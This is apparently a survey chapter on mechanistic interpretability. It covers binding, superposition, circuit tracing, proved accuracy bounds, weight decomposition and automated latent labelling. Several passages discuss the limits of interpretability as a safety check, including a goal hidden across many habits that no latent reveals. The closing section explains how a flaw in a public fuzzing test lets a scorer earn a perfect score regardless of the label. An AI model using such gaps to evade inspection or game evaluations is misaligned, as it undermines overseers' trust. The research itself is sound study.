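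Later work shows that an account of binding can be correct for short lists but fail to extend to longer ones. The usual view was that a model finds which group in the list contains the thing in the question and retrieves the answer from that position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with pairs of lists. In the first list, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the model as it processed the first.

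The model's answer shows what the activation contained. The answer should be "jam" if the activation held a position (second in the list), "ale" if it held the name Ann, and "pie" if it held a pointer to the answer "pie". All three answers occurred. With 20 groups in the list, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the position signal spread to neighbouring groups.

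Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared accounts by how closely they matched the model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The position-only account works for two or three groups, but with 20 groups in Gemma 2 2B it scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely. A formula that adds all three signals, with the position signal spread over nearby groups, scored 0.95. The formula leaves out how the signals boost and suppress one another, but this evidently reduces accuracy only a little on average. The same mixture appeared in nine models from three families, which makes this one of the better examples of researchers explaining a combination as well as its parts.

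### Composition and superposition

Whether a few descriptions can explain many combinations depends on how the network encodes the combinations. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from Anthropic, distinguishes two encoding strategies that people often confuse. Its examples, taken from Thorpe (1989), are codes for coloured shapes in which each neuron is either on or off.

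Four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes. A local code uses 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and each shape, and turns on two at a time. A dense code, which Olah calls superposition, uses only four. Four on-off neurons have 16 patterns, and the code arbitrarily assigns one to each coloured shape, so no neuron stands for red or for square, and a linear probe can't pick out most colours.

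The compositional code is the easiest to explain, but its list of parts tells us the least about how they combine. Eight descriptions cover all 16 objects, and the saving grows quickly with more properties. However, the code creates a binding problem, because a red circle and a blue square together turn on the same four neurons as a blue circle and a red square. A later neuron also can't use a linear function to select black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles, because that is an exclusive-or. The local code avoids both problems, but it needs a separate neuron for each object.

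Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Eight on-off neurons have 256 patterns. If eight concepts can occur in any combination, they need all 256, so the network can't represent a ninth. If only one concept is present at a time, the network can represent 256 concepts, but no two of them together. Real concepts fall between these two cases, because most combinations never occur and their patterns are free for other uses. Thorpe gives an example of this in which the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another.

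The competition is less strict than this suggests, because compressed sensing can recover several overlapping concepts at once if few are active. A real network may recover them less well because its activations are noisy and its methods are simpler.

### Predicting mistakes from angles

If recovery is imperfect, a model should make more mistakes when it has to combine concepts whose directions are close together. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this by ranking combinations by risk before giving the model any of them. Their measure of compositional interference for a set $S$ of concept vectors $a_i$ is

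$$\max_{i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|.$$

For each vector, the measure adds up the absolute values of its overlaps with all the others and divides by the total number of vectors. The score is the largest of these results. Two vectors at right angles score 0, and two that point the same way score 0.5.

The first experiments used SCAN, an artificial task in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The models were small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions, trained on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands and tested on commands they hadn't seen. The vector for "jump" was the average activation at that word.

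The next task used two-step questions such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" The researchers kept only questions for which the model knew both steps separately (who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born), so that a wrong answer would mean it had failed to combine them. In the last task, models recalled facts in ten languages. Lu and colleagues took a vector for each fact from the English prompt and compared it with a set of directions for the target language.

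The table shows how well the ranking separated wrong answers from right ones. The score is roughly the share of wrong answers near the top of the list, averaged over different cut-offs. A random order would give a score equal to the model's overall error rate. For SCAN and Llama's recall of facts, the rows give the settings with the largest and smallest gains.

| Task | Random order | Ranked by interference |
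|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 12 dimensions, 4% of commands | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, 32 dimensions, 16% of commands | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Two-step questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

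The ranking beat a random order in all 11 SCAN settings where the model made a reasonable number of mistakes, and in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B. For two other models, it beat a random order in every language except Chinese on Qwen, or 19 of 20 cases. Qwen's training data contains a lot of Chinese, so the model may retrieve facts in Chinese directly instead of combining an English-centred fact with a language.

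The effect is consistent but small for any single question. On the two-step questions, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was −0.21 for Llama, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. When Lu and colleagues grouped the questions into bins, the correlation was about 0.86 or 0.89 (they report both), but averaging within bins removes most of the variation between questions. The result depended on first subtracting the average activation of each broad group of prompts. Without that step, the correlation changed sign and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. They explain that groups with different error rates also had different typical angles, which hid the relationship within each group. Their explanation seems plausible, especially since the method still worked on OLMo and Qwen when an algorithm chose the groups.

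Simpler explanations don't account for the SCAN results. The relationship between interference and errors mostly held among commands of the same length, and interference predicted errors better than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 settings. Lu and colleagues also trained 75 models on identical data with different random seeds. They compared how well each model's own ranking and the rankings from the other 74 predicted that model's errors. On average, the model's own ranking came 42nd from the bottom, compared with 38th by chance, so each model's angles contain a little information specific to that model. These results are correlational, so they don't show that moving the vectors apart would prevent the errors.

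The study explains a model's mistakes, which are a separate problem from an observer's failure to explain the model. The exclusive-or network never makes a mistake, yet the labels of its neurons don't determine what it does. In the earlier example of three concepts in a plane, the readout gets the strengths wrong when two are present, and simple arithmetic explains exactly how. A high interference score is a sign that a model may get a particular author's birth year wrong, but it doesn't show how the model finds the years it gets right. Overlapping directions may contribute to both problems, but a model with perfectly separated concepts could still be as hard to understand as any other.

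### From small pieces to the whole

Some AI safety researchers argue more generally that understanding a system's parts, and even how they connect, isn't enough to understand the whole. An engineer can know how a transistor works, how transistors form a processor, how a compiler turns code into instructions for the processor, and how to write and train a neural network, and still not understand what the trained network is doing.

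A plan to divide a network into ten thousand small circuits and give each one to a different researcher assumes that explaining the pieces will explain the whole. Nobody expects an explanation of transistors to explain a language model in this way. The smaller the pieces, the more of the work lies in putting them back together. This matters for safety because someone could watch every logic gate in a computer and find nothing wrong while the computer ran a malicious program.

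People have gone from understanding the parts to understanding the whole in some enormous systems, such as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, and chip factories, which are more complicated still. The people who built these systems divided them into modules and limited how the modules could affect one another, largely so that others could work on them. Even with these divisions, the Linux kernel regularly turns out to have security holes that none of its developers had noticed. Ordinary training doesn't reward a neural network for being divided up in this way.

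A better reply is that knowing the pieces helps us find a simpler description one level up. Once engineers understood transistors, they could define logic gates and then ignore the transistors. Similarly, the three signals that Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified predict a model's answers without a description of every attention head. This reply seems right to methodologically minded critics too, but it means that researchers still have to discover the simpler description after labelling the pieces. Understanding the pieces therefore doesn't guarantee understanding the whole, though the argument doesn't establish how often it is enough.

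### Whether everything a network does has interpretable parts

The parts discussed so far have had clear meanings. The strong feature hypothesis holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions, and that each direction stands for something a person could understand. If so, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole model. Few researchers defend the hypothesis in this form, but any plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one depends on something close to it.

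Some concepts don't fit a single direction. Engels, Liao and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that moving an activation around the circle changes the model's answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. On an evenly spaced circle, Monday and Wednesday each give a reading of 0.62 along the direction for Tuesday, so that reading doesn't distinguish them. Adding two days is a rotation of the circle, which is hard to see in a list of seven separate latents. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can reasonably widen the definition of a feature to include circles, but each such change makes the hypothesis harder to test.

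A larger dictionary can also hide structure. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with more latents than it needs might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, instead of six for the individual colours and shapes. At the extreme, it could learn a latent for every example in the data, which would reconstruct every example without explaining how the network represents them.

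Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tried to measure what a sum of latents leaves out. For example, "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B together with an extra component that could use products of pairs of latents. The reconstruction error fell by 41.3%, but most of this reduction doesn't seem to come from interactions. In an earlier version, which added the component to a finished autoencoder, 95.5% of the correction was linear, and a larger ordinary autoencoder might have learned it. Claflin also found a latent whose effect on the model's word choices depended on both formality and emotion (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence, because Claflin chose that latent for being the most sensitive of 7,500. The experiment suggests that sums describe this layer's activations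 fairly well, but it gives less evidence about what later layers compute from them, which is where an exclusive-or would arise.

A system can behave as if it knew something without representing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. For example, a chess program might choose a move after searching through thousands of continuations. It must record the move somewhere, but it may not record the reason for choosing it. Looking for an inner rule or picture doesn't always help, because something still has to use that rule or picture, and eventually this must be machinery that works without consulting another one. Likewise, finding a direction for "Arabic" only begins to explain how a model recognises Arabic. The direction would look the same whether the model was checking the alphabet or analysing the grammar.

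The strongest objection is that much of what matters has turned out to be explicitly represented in the model. Researchers have found directions for refusal and for many ordinary concepts, and changing them changes the model's behaviour. Language models probably don't search as a chess program does within a single pass through their layers, so the chess example may exaggerate the problem. A partial catalogue of a model's parts can also be enough for someone who wants to find a dangerous capability.

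Proving that a capability is absent is much harder. A bacterium behaves as though its goal were to reproduce, but no part of it represents that goal. If an AI system pursued a goal in the same way, through many separate habits that happened to promote it, a researcher could label every latent correctly and find no goal among them.

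## What circuit explanations leave out, and attempts to close the gap

Circuit tracing is an attempt to explain how labelled parts combine in full-sized language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. For one prompt and one output token, the method produces a graph of the latents that contributed to the token and their effects on each other.

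*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph does explain how the model combines these concepts, but every step in making such a graph leaves something out.

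### Replacing parts of the model

Besides attention heads, a transformer has MLP blocks, which process each token position separately. Circuit tracing replaces these with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, while a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, so its latents describe a step of computation. In the cross-layer version, a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the latents' activations at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output of block $\ell$ is

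$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

Transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs imperfectly. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced that model's MLP blocks with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy prompts, where the original model was at least 80% confident.

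To study a particular prompt, researchers add the part of each block's output that the transcoder misses back in as a fixed "error node". The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The same correction would make even a useless transcoder match, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. An error node affects other nodes, but has no label and no causes of its own. In one test, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

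The cross-layer design can also hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits the way Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other in the longer one. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph gives the right answer but misrepresents how the model reaches it.

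### Computing attributions

The next step holds two things fixed at the values they had in the original model: the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each position, and the factors that rescale activations. The direct effect of one latent on another is then linear. If latent $s$ has activation $a_s$, its contribution to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

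and all the contributions to $t$ add up exactly to its input.

The graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why it moved. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph for the next word, "Sally", has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because that word also followed "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this kind of copying with older methods.

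The omission matters more when the model relies mainly on attention. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three latents for "correct answer" that seem to matter, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism, which may involve binding identifiers.

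The graph also omits inactive latents, even when a researcher needs to explain why they were inactive. In Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress "can't answer" latents. Explaining why the model invents an answer about someone, for example, requires knowing why the "can't answer" latents were off. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

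### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues add up each node's influence on the output along paths of every length. If the matrix $A$ contains the absolute strengths of the arrows, scaled so that each node's inputs sum to 1, the total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The default settings keep about one in ten nodes and about one in 500 arrows. The table shows what is lost for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

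| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read therefore leaves out a substantial part of the computation. The missing pieces may each be minor, but together they account for 30% of this measure at the default setting.

### Grouping and labelling

Researchers then group similar latents by hand. In "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers treat the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled all the cases they needed.

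The resulting diagrams are even simpler than the graphs behind them. They often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents for "this is a math problem". Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain, and the completeness scores apply only to the larger graphs.

Labels are another source of error. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could check a latent on all 10,000 possible prompts, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled a latent "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9". They expect labels to be much less accurate for a topic like refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

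Finally, the explanation covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. They can also calculate prompt-independent weights between latents, but interference makes most of these hard to interpret, since two latents that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Restricting the analysis to latents used in addition produced a readable circuit for two-digit sums in general. Researchers can also emphasize pairs that are often active together, but this misses cases where one latent consistently switches another off.

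### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are the successes, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would work on a prompt that somebody needed to understand.

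Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the corrected replacement works like the original model. They changed an activation in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in size. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first latent. Some of that agreement is automatic, because direct effects within the altered layers match by construction. These graphs seem fairly trustworthy over short paths but much less so over long ones.

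Simple arithmetic shows why long explanations are fragile. If an explanation has ten links, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

To be 95% sure of a whole ten-link chain, a researcher would need to be about 99.5% sure of each link, assuming that errors in the links are independent. That is a strong assumption. If the researcher is 95% sure of each link, the chance that the whole chain is correct could be anywhere from 50%, if errors never occur together, to 95%, if they always do. With twenty links, the lowest possible chance is zero. An explanation with an incorrect link may still predict the right output, because another path in the network may have the same effect, but it is wrong about the mechanism.

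### Three explanations of one small network

Errors of this kind are easier to study in a network small enough to test on every input. Wu and colleagues' main example for their group-operation networks is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The network takes one of only 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and has to find $x \star y$, the single rearrangement equivalent to performing both.

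Chughtai and colleagues proposed the first explanation in 2023, using representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every group element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(x \star y)$. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, and proposed that the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer. They didn't explain how a layer of ReLUs multiplies matrices, which left a large gap in the account.

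In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and argued for a different algorithm. In their account, a typical neuron gets almost no input when the combined rearrangement moves a certain object to a certain place. Otherwise it is active and favours answers that don't make that move. But many sets of weights fit this description, including some that would often give wrong answers. The explanation also left out the constants the network adds to its output scores.

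Wu and colleagues concluded that both groups had described the individual neurons correctly, but hadn't explained how the neurons combine. The missing structure was a small set of vectors, $B$, that the representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. For one important representation of the 120 rearrangements, $B$ is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, and together these neurons give a candidate answer $z$ the score

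$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\, b' \in B} b^{\top} \rho(x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1})\, b' \;\text{ReLU}\!\left[a^{\top}(b - b')\right],$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector.

The inputs and the candidate appear only in the combination $x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1}$, which leaves every object in place exactly when $z$ is the correct answer. If the formula is right for one of the 14,400 input pairs, it is therefore right for all of them. When $z$ is correct, the largest products $b^{\top}b'$ come from pairs with $b = b'$, where the ReLU term is zero, so the correct answer does not incur the largest penalties.

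This account also explains why networks learn one of the group's two four-dimensional irreducible representations much more often than the other, which had been a puzzle. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the representation learned more often and ten for the other, so a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### How a proved bound measures understanding

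To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for the real network:

1. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealized network's margin, which is how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones in a way that reduces this margin.
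4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

If the margin is 3 and the limit is 2, the real network must answer correctly, but if the limit is 4, its answer could be right or wrong. A wrong explanation produces an idealized network that differs more from the real one, which normally lowers the proved accuracy and can never raise it above the true accuracy.

We can judge an explanation by how close its bound comes to the network's true accuracy and how much computation it saves. It has to save computation because anyone can find the exact accuracy, without understanding the network, by running it on every input. Here the formula is symmetric, so one run of the idealized network covers every pair. The computation then grows with the square of the group's size, whereas running the network on every input takes computation that grows with the cube.

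Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, whose average accuracy was 100%. Their program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but proved nothing for nearly half. The program based on Stander and colleagues' explanation proved nothing for any of them.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which they had no useful bound and found that many did differ from the explanation. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Yet all 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so without attempting a proof, the researchers might have believed they understood them all.

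A bound of zero is still weak evidence against an explanation, because someone has to turn an informal idea into a program, and overly cautious choices in doing so can ruin the bound even if the explanation is correct. A high bound is much stronger evidence in favour, at least for a network of this size. However, a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them.

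Later work explains why training produces some of this structure. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, with probability one, each neuron in an idealized model of training ends up using a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). The result covers every finite group, but only two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, trained on the complete table of answers. It supports the 2023 observation about neurons, but the explanation of how ReLU neurons combine still rests on Wu and colleagues' inspection and bounds.

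### Conditions for a valid combined explanation

Wu and colleagues' program depends on the symmetries of one task. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose conditions that could apply to any explanation consisting of a series of steps. For each step, the researcher supplies a function $\alpha$ that translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and a function $\gamma$ that translates symbols back into activations. There are four main axioms:

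| | One step | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols match the network's activations | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Output stays the same after replacement | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Write $t_{1..i}$ for the network's first $i$ steps and $h_{1..i}$ for the explanation's. Prefix equivalence then requires that

$$\Pr\left[\alpha_i(t_{1..i}(x)) = h_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

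for inputs $x$ from a chosen distribution. Testing each step separately isn't enough, for the same reason that ten good links can make a bad chain. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known 2023 explanation of a network for modular addition came with evidence for single steps but not for the steps in sequence.

They tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. A shorter example is "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)". In their explanation, the first layer sorts the text into clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test different true/false assignments to the variables, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

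Two explanations describe what the 34 neurons do, one simple and one more detailed. On up to 30.9% of formulas, the simple explanation was wrong about which neurons were active, compared with up to 18.2% for the detailed one. But when the explanation's steps replaced the network's, the simple explanation changed the final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas and the detailed one on at most 1.3%. A verifier that checked only outputs would therefore rate the simple explanation higher, even though it describes the inside of the network less accurately.

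The axioms give a statistical guarantee rather than a proof, and that guarantee depends on what the researcher counts as a match. In the modular addition network, a single-block transformer, the 2023 explanation satisfied every axiom when Palumbo and colleagues ignored internal differences that had no effect on later results. When they compared the second step's values rounded to one decimal place, the explanation failed on essentially every input.

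Gauderis and colleagues propose a more general framework that represents a network as a wiring diagram with a function for each part. A researcher can explain a part by its place in the diagram or by what its function does, and a valid interpretation requires the two explanations to agree. This rules out labels that fit the diagram but not the behaviour, and descriptions of the behaviour that ignore how the network produces it. To find the shortest interpretation that is accurate enough, researchers can redraw the diagram with simpler parts, as long as the network's overall function doesn't change.

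The framework guarantees that exact explanations of the parts reproduce the whole network, whatever its size, but it doesn't guarantee that approximate explanations come close. If each of ten later parts can double an error, an error of 0.01 can grow to about 10. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that aims to bound such effects with renormalization, a set of methods physicists use to decide which small-scale details they can safely ignore.

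### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to choose better parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weights instead of its activations. Their team, based mainly at the company Goodfire, wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece reads along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. The pieces and a remainder add up exactly to the original weight matrix. Attention layers also have weight matrices, so the method can split them the same way as MLP blocks, without holding the attention patterns fixed.

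A second network predicts which pieces the model needs at each token. Training keeps that set small and requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or wholly removed. Testing only the removal of all the others together is not enough, because two pieces may cancel each other, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone would change the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones along with others that an algorithm chooses to change the output as much as possible.

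They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and got about 10,000 working pieces. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token. The table shows the model's prediction loss when only some of the pieces remain. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces that remain | Loss | Share of training |
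|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model well, but the few that supposedly matter for each token perform like a much less trained model. Other methods don't necessarily do better. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a 16-million-latent sparse autoencoder that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though they warn that the comparison between models is rough.

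The harder test is to search for a combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces that damages the output. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the output has moved from the original, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, compared with 67 when the researchers removed all the weight matrices. The pieces labelled unneeded can therefore do a lot of damage in the wrong combination, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable.

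The method guarantees that the pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights, but not that each piece is a single mechanism. In trial decompositions, some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, which is a familiar form of aliasing, now in the weights. With the usual training for each, the method had a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both for the same objectives.

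### Checking a recovered rule

If a network should have learned an exact logical rule, it seems natural to write its behaviour as a formula and compare the formula with the rule. Jha, in *Noise-Tolerant Verification of Compositional Boolean Recovery*, shows that this test can reject a network that has essentially learned the rule. The standard formula joins products of the inputs with exclusive-or. For parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, it is very short. With ten inputs, it has ten terms:

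$$x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus x_{10}.$$

Now suppose that the network gives one wrong answer out of 1,024, when every input is 0. To correct the formula for that case, we have to add

$$(1 \oplus x_1)(1 \oplus x_2)\cdots(1 \oplus x_{10}),$$

which expands into 1,024 terms. Ten of them cancel the original ones, so the new formula has 1,014 terms and looks nothing like parity. Jha reports a network that was only a few hundred wrong answers from parity but had a formula with 24,998 terms. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it can accept a shortcut that gives the right answers on easy inputs without following the rule.

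Jha's alternative is to check whether the network is so close to one rule that no other rule of the same complexity could be equally close. Error-correcting codes use the same idea to recover a damaged message. Any two different rules that join some of ten inputs with exclusive-or disagree on at least 512 of the 1,024 cases, so a network that departs from parity in fewer than 256 cases is closer to parity than to any other such rule. The guarantee is weaker for more complicated rules. If the formulas may contain products of up to five inputs, two rules can differ in as few as 32 cases, and the guarantee holds only if the network makes at most 15 errors.

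Jha tested this on networks for parity, modular addition and modular multiplication, checking separate parts of the output where necessary. The correct rule ranked first among a small set of candidates in 23 of 25 cases. In the other two, the network had not learned that part of the output, and the method correctly flagged the failure.

This guarantee covers the rule that a network's answers follow, not the mechanism that produces them. The limit on size comes mainly from the number of possible inputs, which doubles with every added bit, rather than the number of weights. The ranking can include the correct rule only if that rule is among the candidates. Researchers can list the plausible rules for small arithmetic tasks, but nobody has such a list for most of what a language model does.

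## When a language model scores the explanation

The label on a sparse autoencoder latent is an explanation in ordinary words. Researchers have no short list of rival labels to rank it against, unlike Jha, who had rival rules for parity. A dictionary may also contain millions of latents, too many to check by hand. Researchers therefore have one language model write each label and another test it. Levinson's description scores and Zhang and Wang's ranking test both came from such procedures.

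### From examples to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a widely used version. They run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. A language model called the explainer sees 40 of the passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short label for what they have in common. Another model, the scorer, gets the label and some new passages. There are three common tests:

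- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates at each token.
- Detection: the scorer decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage.
- Fuzzing: each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

For a label about the "tight end" position in American football, a correct fuzzing item marks the words "tight end" in a sentence about a player, while an incorrect one marks "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches.

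The usual score for simulation is the correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_i$, pooled over every token in every passage:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

Detection and fuzzing have yes-or-no answers, for which a common score is balanced accuracy:

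$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{inactive}]\right).$$

If a test has 20 active passages and five inactive ones, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

With the same scorer, fuzzing or detection costs less than $700 per 100,000 latents, while simulation costs at least $3,600. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the two cheaper tests agreed with people about as well as simulation did.

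The tests measure different things, however. One latent's label, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because the scorer could recognise the right sort of word but couldn't predict which passages would activate the latent.

The label and its score also depend on which examples the explainer sees. When the explainer saw only the examples that activated one latent most strongly, it wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. When it saw examples of all strengths, it wrote a label that also covered "buff" and the television series *Buffy*, which scored 0.93. The higher-scoring label listed several unrelated concepts, so a high score doesn't show that a latent has a single meaning. A test that used only the strongest examples would probably have missed that the first label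 was too narrow.

### A fuzzing test that needs no explanation

A scorer could also do well without using the label if the test items contain other clues. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in public scoring data. The main case is Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labels and test results for latents. Chen took 500 random latents from a dictionary for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 fuzzing runs by language models.

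The clue comes from how the code chooses which tokens to mark. In an active passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest one. An inactive passage has no activations to compare, so the code marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. That average also counts active tokens below the 30% threshold.

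Suppose every active passage has three active tokens, with strengths 10, 2 and 1. The code marks only the first, because the others are below 3, but it puts three marks on every inactive passage. Anyone who knows this can get a perfect score for any label, including a wrong one, by answering "no" when a passage has three marks and "yes" otherwise.

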